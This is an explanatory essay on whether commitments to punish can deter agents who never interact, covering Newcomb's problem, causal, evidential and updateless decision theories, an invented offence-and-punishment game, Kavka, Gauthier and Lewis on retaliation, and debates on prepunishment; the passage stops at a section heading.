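# Acausal Coordination in Punishment: How Agents Who Never Interact Can Be Deterred by Commitments to Punish

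## What does it mean to deter someone you will never interact with?

Deterrence prevents an act through the prospect of a penalty for whoever commits it. It involves a *potential offender*, an agent deciding whether to commit the act, and a *punisher*, an agent whose policy is to penalize offenders, usually at some loss to itself. Ordinarily, the potential offender learns about the punisher by watching it or hearing from it. Decision theorists have also considered a case in which the two never meet or communicate, and know of each other only by working out what the other must be like. If the potential offender concludes from this reasoning that someone has a policy of punishing the act, it may hold back even though no one has warned it.

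Few people have written directly about whether that can work, or whether a punisher has any reason to keep such a policy. The existing work is spread across philosophy papers, game theory and threads on LessWrong, an online forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in February 2009. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, an online chronology, LessWrong became the main place to discuss one of the theories described below.

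### A policeman that has shot nobody

One of those threads is in the comments on *Crime and punishment*, a post that was on LessWrong by April 2011. A commenter there described deterrence as an attempt to guarantee in advance that a crime will be punished. Another gave the example of a city that hires a robot policeman and publishes its source code, which has it shoot anyone who commits a violent crime from that day on. A criminal mastermind reads the code and shelves his plans until he can find a way around the robot, but an ordinary hoodlum doesn't read it and changes his behavior only after he has seen the robot shoot other criminals.

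The hoodlum responds to *causal deterrence*, meaning punishments he has already seen, while the mastermind responds to *subjunctive deterrence*, meaning what would happen after an offence. The name comes from the grammar of the thought "if I were to do this, they would punish me". In another version from the thread, the code contains a bug, too subtle even for the mastermind to spot, that stops the robot from ever loading its gun. The mastermind still stays at home until he notices that offenders are walking about unharmed, while the hoodlum carries on as before. So subjunctive deterrence depends on a belief about the punisher, and that belief can be wrong.

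One participant objected that the two cases are essentially the same. The hoodlum must also think "if I did that, the robot would shoot me", or the shootings would teach him nothing. And the mastermind can read code only because he has spent years running programs and seeing what they do. This seems right as psychology. But the objector accepted that the cases differ in whether anyone has to be punished before the prospect of punishment deters, and that difference is what matters for agents who never meet.

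A punisher has good reason to care about that difference. In the thread's example, the United States announces just after the Second World War that it will use nuclear weapons on any country that tries to build its own. Leaders who made such a threat would badly want the announcement alone to deter other countries. The objector replied that even this threat would have drawn much of its force from the bombs already dropped on Japan. Deterrence that owes nothing to earlier punishments is hard to find in history and appears mostly in thought experiments.

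### Policies, commitments and influence without contact

The robot's code is a *policy*, a rule that sets what an agent does in every situation it might face, including those that never arise. In a city of masterminds, the line of code about shooting never runs, but it still deters them. A *commitment* is a policy that the agent will follow even when doing so no longer benefits it. The robot is committed automatically because it cannot reconsider. An agent that thinks through each case afresh needs some way to bind itself, or a way of reasoning that does not reconsider whether to follow the policy.

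The robot story still has an ordinary causal chain, since programmers wrote the code, the city published it and the mastermind read it. Suppose instead (this step is not in the thread) that the city keeps the code secret, and the mastermind uses what he knows about cities and programmers to predict what people like these would write. If he predicts well, his decision still depends on theirs, because laxer programmers would have written a laxer program and he would have expected one. Yet their choice of code has had no causal effect on him. This is *acausal influence*, in which one agent's choice depends on another's through prediction or similar reasoning, without a causal path from the other agent's choice to their own.

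LessWrong's entry on acausal trade, in which two agents each do what the other wants because each predicts the other, describes several ways the agents can be separated. They may not know each other's location, or something may prevent them from communicating with or affecting each other. One may live in the other's future. In the most extreme case, they lie outside each other's light cones, so far apart that no signal can pass between them. Neither then has direct evidence that the other exists, so each has only a model of the other to rely on.

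If the punisher lives after the offender, the offence can affect it in the normal way, and it can punish by undoing something the offender wanted to last. If no signal passes in either direction, the offence can hurt the punisher and the punishment can hurt the offender only if each cares about what happens in the other's part of the world. The LessWrong entry defends that assumption by pointing out that people already mind the suffering of strangers in distant countries and of the long dead. An agent with such concerns can be made worse off by events in a place it will never see. However, the entry is about favours, and it lists retaliation among the things its traders cannot count on, so applying its setting to punishment needs a separate defence.

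### Newcomb's problem and three theories of choice

Philosophers have mostly used Newcomb's problem to argue about whether an agent should take acausal influence into account when it decides. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophy in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

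*Causal decision theory* is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. The agent's choice cannot change what is in the opaque box, and taking both boxes brings $1,000 more in either case, so a causal decision theorist takes both. People who reason this way usually leave without the million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports defenders' reply that the problem is unusual in that it rewards irrationality.

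*Evidential decision theory* is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000, so an evidential decision theorist takes one box.

*Updateless decision theory* is the view that an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it is in. Wei Dai proposed it in a 2009 LessWrong post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes this policy as the best mapping from observations to actions, as judged by the agent's prior beliefs. The box is full when the agent's policy is to take one box, so an updateless agent also takes one.

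The updateless agent and the evidential theorist choose differently when both boxes are transparent. In this version, which MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) analyse in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, the predictor fills the second box if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing the million. An evidential theorist who sees the million takes both boxes, as a causal theorist does, because the choice gives no further evidence about what the box contains. The updateless agent takes only the million, because agents with that policy are the ones who find the box full. In their analysis, the expected winnings are about $11,000 for an agent that takes both boxes and $990,010 for one that acts as it would have wanted to commit itself to act. A punisher looking at an offence that has already happened is in a similar position, since it can see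 what its policy was meant to influence.

In the formal treatment by MacDermott and colleagues, the theories differ in how they calculate expected utility. A causal theorist treats the act as if it were set from outside, which removes the link between the act and whatever the predictor knew about the agent. An evidential theorist conditions on the act and so keeps the link. An updateless agent evaluates the whole decision rule instead of the single act, and does not condition on what it has since observed. Both changes are necessary, because an agent that chooses among rules but still conditions on the full box in front of it will generally take both boxes.

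Causal theorists can still value commitments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they can agree that, before the predictor makes its prediction, it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, while holding that actually taking one box later is irrational. The dispute is about agents who had no chance to cultivate the disposition in time, and these will often include agents who never interact.

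Agents who think alike can also influence each other acausally, without a predictor. The usual example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between isolated psychological twins. Each twin does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A causal decision theorist defects because its choice cannot affect the twin's. An evidential decision theorist cooperates because doing so is good evidence that the twin will too. MacDermott and colleagues find the same split among updateless agents, which cooperate if they reason evidentially and defect if they reason causally.

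### A small game of offence and punishment

The following game and its payoffs are invented to serve as a running example. The potential offender moves first. If they offend, they gain 2 and the punisher loses 4. The punisher can then punish, in which case the punisher loses another 1 and the offender loses 5.

| What happens | Potential offender | Punisher |
|---|---|---|
| No offence | 0 | 0 |
| Offence, no punishment | 2 | −4 |
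| Offence, then punishment | −3 | −5 |

A punished offence is the worst outcome for both the punisher and the offender. The punisher's best outcome is no offence, and the offender's is an offence that goes unpunished.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. A strategy here is a full plan, so the punisher's strategy includes what it would do after an offence, even if none occurs. One Nash equilibrium is "no offence" together with "punish any offence". If the potential offender switched to offending, its payoff would fall from 0 to −3. If the punisher switched to never punishing, it would still get 0, because there is no offence to punish.

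"Offend" and "never punish" also form an equilibrium, because the offender would drop from 2 to 0 by holding back and the punisher would drop from −4 to −5 by punishing. The remaining combinations are not equilibria. A potential offender that holds back could gain 2 by offending if the punisher never punishes, and an offender could raise its payoff from −3 to 0 by stopping if the punisher always punishes.

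Punishment can deter without being certain. If the punisher punishes with probability *p*, offending is worth 2 − 5*p* to the offender, which is negative when *p* is above 0.4. A potential offender may therefore have reason to hold back even if its rough model of the punisher leaves a good deal of doubt about whether the punisher would act.

*Subgame perfection*, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, is the stricter requirement that strategies also be best replies at every point the game could reach. After an offence, the punisher gets −5 if it punishes and −4 if it doesn't, so it does better not to punish. A potential offender that reasons backwards from there expects no punishment, and offends for a gain of 2. "Offend, never punish" is therefore subgame perfect, but "No offence, punish any offence" is not, because it depends on a punishment that the punisher would not want to carry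 out.

Economists know this structure from markets. In Ray's *Subgame Perfection*, an encyclopaedia entry, a firm considers entering an industry, and the existing firm can accommodate it or fight. The equilibrium in which the newcomer stays out depends on what Ray calls an "incredible threat" to fight. A textbook chapter also titled *Subgame Perfection* gives payoffs for a similar case, in which a coffee van considers competing with an established café. If the van stays away, the café gets 5 and the van gets 1. If the van comes, each gets 2 if the café tolerates it and 0 if the café starts a price war. The café wants the van's owner to expect a price war, but once the van has arrived, the café does better by tolerating it.

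Subgame perfection has a mixed record of predicting what people do. Ray cites experiments on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Subgame perfection predicts that the proposer will offer the smallest possible unit and the responder will accept it. In the experiments, offers were about 40% of the pot, and responders turned down low ones. Ray adds that this contradicts the theory only if the players care about nothing but money. Someone who resents a low offer may prefer refusing it to taking the money, in which case refusing involves no commitment.

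That explanation doesn't apply in the invented game, because the punisher's loss of 1 already accounts for any satisfaction it takes in punishing. The punisher in the game can also see whether an offence has happened, which agents with no contact could only predict. A potential offender with no contact has to judge whether the punisher will decide after the offence, in which case offending is safe, or will keep to its policy at a loss. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so the offender can tell them apart only by modelling how the punisher reasons.

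## Why carry out a punishment once the offence has happened?

In the invented game, punishing an offence only adds to the punisher's loss. This creates a credibility problem, because a punisher that reconsiders after the offence will choose not to punish, and anyone who foresees this will not be deterred.

Nuclear strategists faced this problem. Zagare (2023) criticises classical deterrence theory for treating states as rational when they are being deterred but irrational when they are deterring others. He cites Bernard Brodie, an early theorist of deterrence, who wrote in 1959 that an enemy must expect "vindictive and irrational" behaviour from the state it attacks. Whether this is a contradiction depends on whether retaliating would be irrational, and philosophers disagree about that.

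### A threat made twenty times

Reinhard Selten's chain store paradox of 1978 casts doubt on the idea that a punisher gains by punishing the first offender when it expects more. A chain store has branches in 20 towns and faces one possible competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter, and the payoffs in each town are those of the café and the coffee van, so the store gets 5 if the competitor stays out, 2 if it tolerates an entrant and 0 if it starts a price war.

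Backward induction begins in the last town. The store has no later competitors to deter, so it does better to tolerate the twentieth competitor, who therefore enters. The nineteenth competitor knows that the store will tolerate the twentieth whatever happens in town 19, so a price war there would gain the store nothing later. The nineteenth competitor therefore enters too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every competitor enters, the store tolerates them all, and it ends up with 40.

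Suppose instead that the store fights every entrant in the first 17 towns and gives in only in the last three. If the first 17 competitors believe this and stay out, the store makes 91. Even if ten of them enter and the store fights them all, it makes 41, still more than 40. Selten accepted the induction argument as correct game theory, but he thought deterrence was a reasonable policy for people, who often decide by routine or by imagining how events will unfold.

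A little doubt about the store's motives also makes its threat believable. If competitors think there is a small chance that the store enjoys price wars, a store that doesn't may still gain by fighting early, because each fight strengthens their suspicion. This kind of deterrence depends on reputation, so it works only if later competitors find out what happened to earlier ones. A punisher whose actions no future offender will learn about is in the same position as the store in the twentieth town, with no reputation to gain from punishing.

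### Right to intend, wrong to do

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, considered a punisher in that position: a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It fears that leaks or spies would expose a bluff, so it must really intend to retaliate. Yet if the attack came, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people, and the fallout might destroy the human race.

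Kavka calls this a *special deterrent situation*. An agent is in one when it reasonably and correctly believes four things:

- It probably has to intend to inflict a harmful penalty on innocent people if it is to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence.
- That intention would very likely deter the offence.
- The harms of the offence and of the penalty are both very large and roughly equal, or the penalty does less harm.
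- If the offence occurred anyway, the agent would have conclusive moral reasons not to inflict the penalty.

The definition requires a real intention to punish, which excludes cases where a bluff would work. Deterrence depends only on what the potential offender believes, and Kavka thinks a bluff is usually enough, so he expects few real situations to fit the definition. Cases where agents know each other only by prediction may fit it more often, because a potential offender with an accurate model of the punisher would know if it were bluffing.

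Kavka assumes that when enormous harm and serious injustice are at stake, one should do whatever has the best expected results. Forming the intention to retaliate will probably prevent a disaster, at a small risk of having to act on it, so it is right to form it. But Kavka defines the case so that retaliating would be wrong. It can therefore be right to intend what it would be wrong to do, which contradicts the principle that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. Kavka finds this principle, at least implicitly, in Aquinas, Kant and Sidgwick.

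Kavka's explanation is that deterrent intentions are unusual. People normally intend to do something because they want to do it or want its results. A punisher wants to *have* the intention because of its effect on others, and may have no wish to carry it out. Kavka calls such intentions "self-stultifying" because, if they succeed, there is no occasion to act on them.

Even so, a rational and morally good agent may be unable to form the intention to punish. Kavka argues that such an agent cannot intend something while seeing conclusive reasons against doing it, and that making a vow won't change this. A vengeful agent would have no such difficulty. To form the intention, the good agent would have to corrupt itself, perhaps through re-education that left it caring more about retribution than about innocent lives. Strategists had already discussed handing the decision to someone eager to punish,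 or to a machine that retaliates automatically. Kavka adds the option of handing it to the punisher's own future self. He also concludes that someone who is already vengeful might do wrong by reforming.

### Does a rational threat make the punishment rational?

The philosopher David Gauthier denied that it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to do so. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs his 1984 argument. Intending to retaliate serves the agent's aims best, because it will probably prevent the attack, so the intention is rational. Nobody can rationally intend an act that they know would be irrational. Therefore retaliating must also be rational.

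As MacIntosh remarks, this looks like a non sequitur. It would be useful to the agent if retaliation were rational, but that does not make it rational. Gauthier offers a better defence by judging acts by the dispositions behind them. An agent that picks the best act on each occasion cannot believably threaten to do something that would leave it worse off. If it instead picks the most useful disposition first and then acts on it, its threats can be believed and it will suffer fewer attacks. On this view, an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that it was rational to adopt, even when the act brings only loss.

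*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) describes a similar case with a promise instead of a threat. Two farmers would each do better if they harvested both farms together, and one farm is ready a week before the other. Its owner is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect. Once his own crops are in, helping his neighbour would take work and gain him nothing. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help him, so both harvest alone. Gauthier concludes that the retiring farmer misunderstands his reasons, because he ought to compare whole courses of action. He cannot choose to give a sincere assurance and then break it, because giving it sincerely includes intending to keep it. The best course he can choose is to promise help and then provide it, and that is his reason for providing it.

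The farmer example supports punishment less well than it seems to. A farmer who returns the help is still better off than if he had harvested alone, whereas a punisher that carries out a failed threat is worse off than if it had never had the policy (−5 instead of −4). By 1994, Gauthier defended the intentions behind assurances but no longer those behind threats. Anyone who defends carrying out a failed threat has to judge the policy by its prospects before the offence.

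David Lewis thought no such defence was needed. In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, Lewis (1984) agrees with most of Gauthier's paper but denies that an act must be rational because it was rational to intend it. Forming the intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate acts, and one can be right while the other is wrong. It may be "rational to commit oneself to irrational behavior". Gauthier had replied that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Lewis sees no inconsistency, because the two judgments are about different things. He does find it sad that, if deterrence fails, rightly forming the intention may cause one to retaliate wrongly.

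In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin (1985) puts Kavka and Lewis among those who treat making a threat and carrying it out as separate questions. He puts himself and Gauthier among those who hold that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no further justification.

Another objection, which MacIntosh credits to Mark Vorobej, accepts Gauthier's view that an act is rational if the disposition behind it is rational. The most useful disposition before an attack is to retaliate, but once the attack has happened it is more useful to be disposed to refrain, and a free agent can choose again. So retaliating is irrational even by Gauthier's standard, and a well-informed agent would know this in advance. Gauthier would answer that the agent already allowed for the chance that deterrence would fail when it adopted the disposition, so considering the failure again would count it twice. MacIntosh rejects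 this answer because deterrence was still possible when the agent adopted the disposition, and after the attack it no longer is.

MacIntosh would change the agent's preferences instead. If acquiring a desire to retaliate serves an agent's present aims, then acquiring it is rational, and the agent can later retaliate without departing from ordinary decision theory. Lewis considers a similar idea in a footnote and finds it unconvincing, because retaliating would satisfy the implanted desire but would not serve the agent's desires as a whole. In the invented game, MacIntosh's punisher would have to change its own payoffs so that it preferred punishing an offence to letting it pass. That would make the threat credible, but only if the punisher can change its preferences before the potential offender decides.

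Lewis also thought that the paradox had nothing to do with real nuclear weapons. A commander who had just suffered an attack could never know that retaliation was useless, since it might disarm the enemy or stop the war. He thought the threat to do only what might be useful was frightening enough to deter an attack. He also set aside cases in which a punisher has staked its reputation on its threat, because punishing then achieves something. These exclusions leave few human cases, but they do leave the punisher that has no contact with any potential offender, which can be quite sure that punishing will not improve its reputation with anyone.

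### Judging the policy from before the offence

Vorobej's objection relies on the agent choosing afresh once it knows about the offence, but an updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen without that knowledge. An extension of the invented game, again with made-up numbers, shows under what conditions that policy includes punishing.

Let *h* be the harm that an offence does to the punisher and *c* the cost of punishing it. Suppose that a share *p* of potential offenders correctly predict the punisher's policy and hold back if it is to punish. The rest offend whatever the policy is, whether from ignorance, from recklessness or because they refuse to heed any policy at all. If the punisher never punishes, everyone offends and it gets −*h* from each encounter. If it always punishes, it loses nothing to those who hold back and loses *h* + *c* to each of the others, so its average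 payoff is −(1 − *p*)(*h* + *c*). Punishing is the better policy when

(1 − *p*)(*h* + *c*) < *h*, which is the same as *p* > *c*/(*h* + *c*).

In the basic game *h* is 4 and *c* is 1, so the threshold is 0.2. If half of the potential offenders heed the policy, the punisher's expected payoff is −2.5 with the policy and −4 without it. If only a tenth do, its expected payoff with the policy is −4.5, and it would do better never to punish. The punisher avoids a loss of 4 for each potential offender who is deterred and loses an extra 1 for each one it punishes, so deterring one offsets punishing four. If there is only one potential offender, *p* is the probability that it heeds the policy.

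Kavka's cases fit the same formula. If the penalty does about as much harm as the offence, and the punisher minds both equally, then *c* is about equal to *h* and the threshold for *p* is one half. Kavka requires that the intention would very likely deter, so *p* is well above one half.

The formula counts only potential offenders whose choice depends on the punisher's actual policy. The mastermind who missed the bug in the robot policeman's code stays at home whether or not the robot can load its gun, so he gives the city no reason to fix the bug. The same is true of someone who assumes without evidence that all punishers are fierce. A punisher facing only such people could let every offence go unpunished without losing anything.

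An agent that updates on the offence ignores *p*. Once the offence has happened, it knows that this offender was going to offend anyway, so it compares −5 for punishing with −4 for not punishing, and the difference is *c* whatever *p* was. It therefore decides not to punish, even if 99% of potential offenders would have heeded a policy of punishing. Those 99% predict this and offend, so the agent gets −4 from every encounter, while an agent that always punishes loses 0.05 on average. Evidential reasoning doesn't help an agent that has already seen the offence, for the same reason that an evidential theorist takes both boxes when both are transparent.

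Silas Barta stated the updateless argument for punishment in the comments on *Crime and punishment*. People cannot be the sort who would punish, and get the benefits of that, if they spare the offender in the one branch of events where a crime has happened. Barta pointed out that this reason for punishing doesn't require any punishment to cause a benefit. The punishers are better off than they would have been if they had been lenient.

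He left open how heavy a punishment the argument can justify. In the invented model, it justifies a punishment only if the punisher's own loss from carrying it out, *c*, is less than *hp*/(1 − *p*). That limit is 4 when half of the potential offenders heed the policy and 1 when a fifth do. The model doesn't limit how much the offender suffers unless the punisher cares about that suffering or loses something by inflicting it.

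Lewis could accept all of this arithmetic. It proves that the policy was worth adopting, which he never doubted, but he would still say that the punisher does wrong by carrying out the punishment. However, a potential offender is predicting what the punisher will do after the offence. A punisher that approves of the policy but doesn't punish, because it disapproves of punishing, never had the policy. So it must bind itself in advance or, if it never had the chance, be an agent that doesn't reconsider once the offence has happened. The central disagreement is over whether an agent should still give weight to outcomes that it now knows did not happen. Someone who thinks it shouldn't can point out that the updateless punisher has already failed to deter this offender, and knowingly accepts a loss of 1 for no benefit that can still occur.

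*Crime and punishment* takes up a commenter's point that punishing people who cannot be deterred does not deter others like them, and concludes that the law needs a notion of culpability and should treat such people more lightly. In the model, each exemption saves the punisher *c*. But the offence itself cannot justify an exemption, because every offender has turned out not to be deterred, and a punisher that spared them all for that reason would deter no one. An independent sign, such as a brain condition, can justify an exemption if others cannot fake it.

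### Does the human urge to punish follow this reasoning?

Few people who want a murderer punished have worked out a threshold for *p*. In *Good and Real* (2006), Gary Drescher suggests that they may be responding to the same considerations without knowing it. He argues that natural selection favoured minds that act on a link between an act and a goal even when the act does not cause the goal. People who are moved by such a link without recognizing it tend to think that others simply deserve good treatment or, in the case of retribution, bad treatment.

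Barta's *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* (2010) quotes this passage and builds on it with the puzzle of Parfit's hitchhiker. In Barta's version, a perfect predictor finds someone dying in the desert and rescues them only if they will pay it one cent afterwards. Paying gains them nothing by then, yet only people who would pay survive. Barta compares natural selection to the predictor. People alive today inherited the dispositions that got their ancestors through such filters, and they experience those dispositions as a sense of what they ought to do. In the other thread, he applied the idea to punishment and claimed that people want to punish in largely the same cases where his argument implies they should.

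Neither post offers data to support that match. Barta discusses experiments, reviewed in Joshua Greene's dissertation, in which people condemned an act and stuck to their verdict even after the experimenters removed every bad consequence they could name. Greene took this as a sign of poor reasoning, while Barta suggests the verdicts might rest on something other than future effects. People may well also have just been acting on strong feelings, whatever those feelings evolved to do.

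Reputation is a simpler explanation for the urge. In a small group, everyone soon hears whether a victim hit back, and people known for hitting back suffer fewer offences. The group resembles the chain store's twenty towns, except that nobody knows which town is last. Natural selection could then have produced a liking for revenge through ordinary cause and effect. One commenter on *Crime and punishment* said that people punish because they evolved to enjoy it, and that punishment deters crime whether or not they are thinking about deterrence. Another said that being too eager to punish is dangerous, since peaceful neighbours may kill someone they have come to fear.

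The first reply to Barta's hitchhiker post makes a similar objection. The commenter supposes that evolution gave people a dislike of breaking promises and faces that give away their lies. The driver reads the hitchhiker's face, and the hitchhiker pays because breaking the promise would feel worse, so textbook decision theory explains the whole exchange. Barta objects that explanations of this type assume an extra desire, while his own assumes only a limit on how people decide. He concedes that the two predict the same behaviour in his example, so watching hitchhikers pay would not show which is right.

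The urge to punish should be stronger in front of witnesses if it serves reputation, but if it tracks prediction, it should depend on how well potential offenders could foresee the punishment, whether or not anyone sees it carried out. Secret revenge doesn't refute the reputation account, though, because an urge that evolved where secrets were hard to keep might still operate in private.

If offenders seldom get caught, deterrence of either kind requires heavier penalties for those who do. One participant in the *Crime and punishment* thread suggested that outrage ignores the chance of detection, and guessed that it evolved in close-knit communities where detection was rarely a problem. If so, it evolved where reputations form easily. This is a guess from a forum comment, but together with reputation's simpler mechanism, it makes reputation the more likely origin of outrage.

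Wherever it came from, the urge for revenge may still matter to agents who never meet. People who want revenge for its own sake will take it even when nobody is watching and it leaves them worse off. A potential offender who predicts how such a person will act can therefore expect punishment without assuming that the person follows an updateless decision theory. Lewis believed that in people like us, vengefulness comes packaged with love of country and solidarity with one's countrymen. If he was right, a distant potential offender who knew only that its victims were loyal to one another would have some reason to expect them to retaliate.

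## Can a punishment deter if the offence does not cause it?

In the cases so far, the offence came first and caused the punishment, so anyone who expected to be punished for offending had an ordinary reason not to offend. That reason disappears between agents with no causal contact in either direction. The offence cannot cause the punishment, so the punisher has to act on a prediction of the offence. Philosophers have studied the same problem in a more familiar setting, where the authorities foresee a crime and punish it before it happens. They call this *prepunishment* and the usual kind *postpunishment*.

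### A fine paid in advance

Christopher New started the debate in 1992 with *Time and Punishment*. In his example, which Tomlin quotes in *Retributivism and Prepunishment*, Algy intends to break the speed limit on a remote stretch of Alaskan road at 10.31 the next morning. He radios Ben, a traffic policeman who cannot reach him, and offers to pay the fine if Ben issues it before the offence. If Ben waits, Algy will flee and never pay. Ben issues the fine, and the next morning Algy speeds as promised.

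According to Preston Greene's *The Real-Life Issue of Prepunishment* (2022), New expected most people to find prepunishment wrong and dismissed their reaction as "mere prejudice". A blog post about New's article, *The Ethics of Prepunishment (Part One)* (2012), explains his argument that someone who has not yet committed a crime differs from someone who never will. He holds that an offender can settle the moral account before or after the offence, just as a buyer can pay for a television before or after delivery. In New's view, only ignorance of the future prevents us from punishing people before they offend.

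Most replies were about whether prepunishment is just. Saul Smilansky, for instance, objected that until the crime happens, the person can still decide against it and should have the chance to. Hardly anyone doubted that prepunishment would deter. New took it for granted. Milevski went further in *The Utilitarian Justification of Prepunishment* (2014), writing that if the authorities could foresee every crime and knew how long to detain each person to stop it, they would have "a perfect system of crime prevention".

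Algy's case might have made them hesitate, because once he has paid the fine, it gives him no reason to slow down. Milevski himself remarks that a person in that position may even feel entitled to offend.

### Fired on Monday for Friday's theft

Greene (2021), in *The Consequentialist Problem with Prepunishment*, argued against the assumption with a story about a company called MegaTech. It has laid off its payroll staff, and every Friday it lets employees into the vault to take their own salaries. To prevent theft, MegaTech predicts on Monday who would steal on Friday and fires them. The predictions are reliable enough to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that these employees would steal. MegaTech has no penalty for people who actually steal.

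An employee who was not fired on Monday would later be alone in the vault. Greene makes this employee as easy to deter as possible, someone who would leave the money if taking it carried the slightest risk of causing a punishment. But it carries none, because any firing would already have happened. So the employee would steal, the predictors foresee this, and MegaTech fires the employee on Monday. The employee protests that they had no plan to steal and knew about the penalty. Their boss replies that they would have stolen if the company had let them reach the vault.

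A system of postpunishment that caught only a few thieves would give the employee more reason to be honest on Friday than MegaTech's excellent predictions do. Changing the penalty does not help either. If MegaTech gave predicted thieves six lashes on Monday and let them keep their jobs, the lashes would be over by Friday whether or not they then stole.

MegaTech could also punish only those who on Monday already intend to steal. Greene compares this to Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which someone offers a prize for intending tonight to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow. A person who wants the prize has reason to try to form the intention tonight, but will have no reason to drink the toxin tomorrow. Similarly, MegaTech's employees would have reason to avoid intending to steal, but still no reason to avoid stealing.

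The threat can influence people before the prediction is made. Postpunishment changes how likely a person thinks punishment is if they offend, but prepunishment leaves that probability at zero and works, if at all, by getting people to change what they want or limit their own options. An employee warned in time could try to become someone who wouldn't steal even when it was safe, or could arrange never to be alone in the vault.

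Greene imagines John, who would murder his ex-wife if he had a gun and could get away with it. Whether John can avoid prepunishment, which is punishment before the crime, depends on when the authorities make their prediction. If they make it before he decides whether to buy a gun, leaving the shop without one won't change the prediction. If they make it only after a purchase, he can escape punishment by not buying. Greene therefore suggests that nobody should be prepunished until they have taken a "substantial step" towards the crime.

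American law already has a similar rule. Under the Model Penal Code, which many states borrow from, a conviction for attempted murder requires an intention to kill and a substantial step, such as lying in wait for the victim. Greene argues that such a conviction can plausibly be read as punishment for the murder that would have followed if the police had not intervened. On another reading, the crime is the intention together with the step. On either reading, the step comes before the arrest and helps to cause it, so the law can deter that step in the ordinary way.

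### People who obey because of the penalty

Greene distinguishes three responses to a threat of postpunishment. The *willingly compliant* would obey the law without the threat, the *noncompliant* break it despite the threat, and the *grudgingly compliant* obey only because of the threat.

A switch to pure prepunishment affects only the grudgingly compliant. Under the old system, they stayed honest because of the penalty. Under the new one, they would steal once they were in the vault, so MegaTech fires them along with the noncompliant. Greene predicts a mass purge of everyone except the willingly compliant. A country that made the same change would imprison many people who had never broken the law and, under the old system, never would have.

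In Philip K. Dick's story *The Minority Report*, which inspired the MegaTech case, the police make very few arrests because everyone knows they would foresee a crime. Greene thinks arrests would rise sharply unless people quickly changed their preferences or bound themselves, and he makes the same objection to Milevski's perfect system. The number of arrests would depend on how well people can do either, and Greene offers no data on that.

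He also considers systems that use both kinds of punishment. The first three columns below are his, and the last uses the payoffs from the invented game, in which the offender gains 2 from an offence and loses 5 from a punishment.

| Chance of prepunishment | Chance of postpunishment | Overall chance for someone who would offend | Value of offending for someone not prepunished |
|---|---|---|---|
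| 50% | 50% | 75% | −0.5 |
| 80% | 10% | 82% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 80% | 82% | −2 |

The overall figure is the share of people the authorities catch beforehand plus the share they catch later. In the second row, that is 80% plus a tenth of the remaining 20%.

The second and third systems punish the same share of people who would offend, but they treat a grudgingly compliant person differently. This person would hold back if the chance of postpunishment were 80%, so accurate predictors would not punish them. If the chance were only 10%, they would try to offend. They would then have an 80% chance of losing 5 before they could do so, and their expected payoff would be −3.7 instead of 0. Greene concludes that a society should keep its postpunishment much more credible than its prepunishment.

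### Transparent boxes and the hitchhiker

Greene's employee asks what would be best given the situation in the vault. In a footnote, Greene connects this way of choosing with two problems from decision theory.

If the penalty leaves the offence possible, as the lashes do, the case resembles Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. By Friday, employees know whether they were lashed, just as the player can see whether the predictor put in the million. Stealing corresponds to taking both boxes. Firing, which prevents the offence, resembles Parfit's hitchhiker. The driver rescues only people who would pay once they were safe, and MegaTech admits to the vault only people who would leave the money alone once they were inside. In both cases, an agent who benefits from a favourable prediction can then gain a little more by acting against it.

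Agents who follow causal or evidential decision theory would steal, for the same reasons that they would take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Under theories that require agents to follow the best policy, which Greene takes to include Gauthier's, they should not steal. If one of these theories is right, prepunishment deters rational agents, even in the vault.

Suppose that the predictors are right 90% of the time about thieves and honest employees alike, and that the invented payoffs are −5 for being fired and 2 for stealing successfully. An employee whose policy is to steal has a 90% chance of losing 5 and a 10% chance of gaining 2, for an expected payoff of −4.3. An employee whose policy is to refrain has an expected payoff of −0.5, because the predictors wrongly identify one honest employee in ten as a thief. With these payoffs, refraining is the better policy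 whenever the predictors are right more than about 58% of the time.

Some people seem to find this kind of reasoning natural. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz found that many of his students, after some discussion, agreed that their case for taking one box also applied when both boxes were transparent. They argued that committing to one box makes the million likely. Schwarz accepts, as causal theorists do, that anyone who can bind themselves before the prediction should do so. The policy theories go further and advise the employee to leave the money alone even if they never bound themselves.

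The evidential theorist's answer changes if the penalty is hidden. In another invented variant, MegaTech secretly takes 5 on Monday from the pension of each person it predicts will steal. Stealing on Friday is then strong evidence that the money is already gone, just as taking both boxes in the original Newcomb problem is strong evidence that the opaque box is empty. If the predictions are 90% accurate, the evidential theorist expects −2.5 from stealing and −0.5 from refraining, and so refrains, while a causal theorist still steals.

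Participants in an online discussion debated whether a time traveller should steal Hitler's wallet to punish him for his future crimes. One advised punishers to tell everyone that they punish future crimes, but to carry out each punishment so that nobody notices it until after the crime. A visible penalty deters only people who would take one box in Newcomb's problem even when both boxes are transparent, while a hidden penalty also deters people who take one box only when they can't see inside.

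### Does prepunishment add anything to ordinary deterrence?

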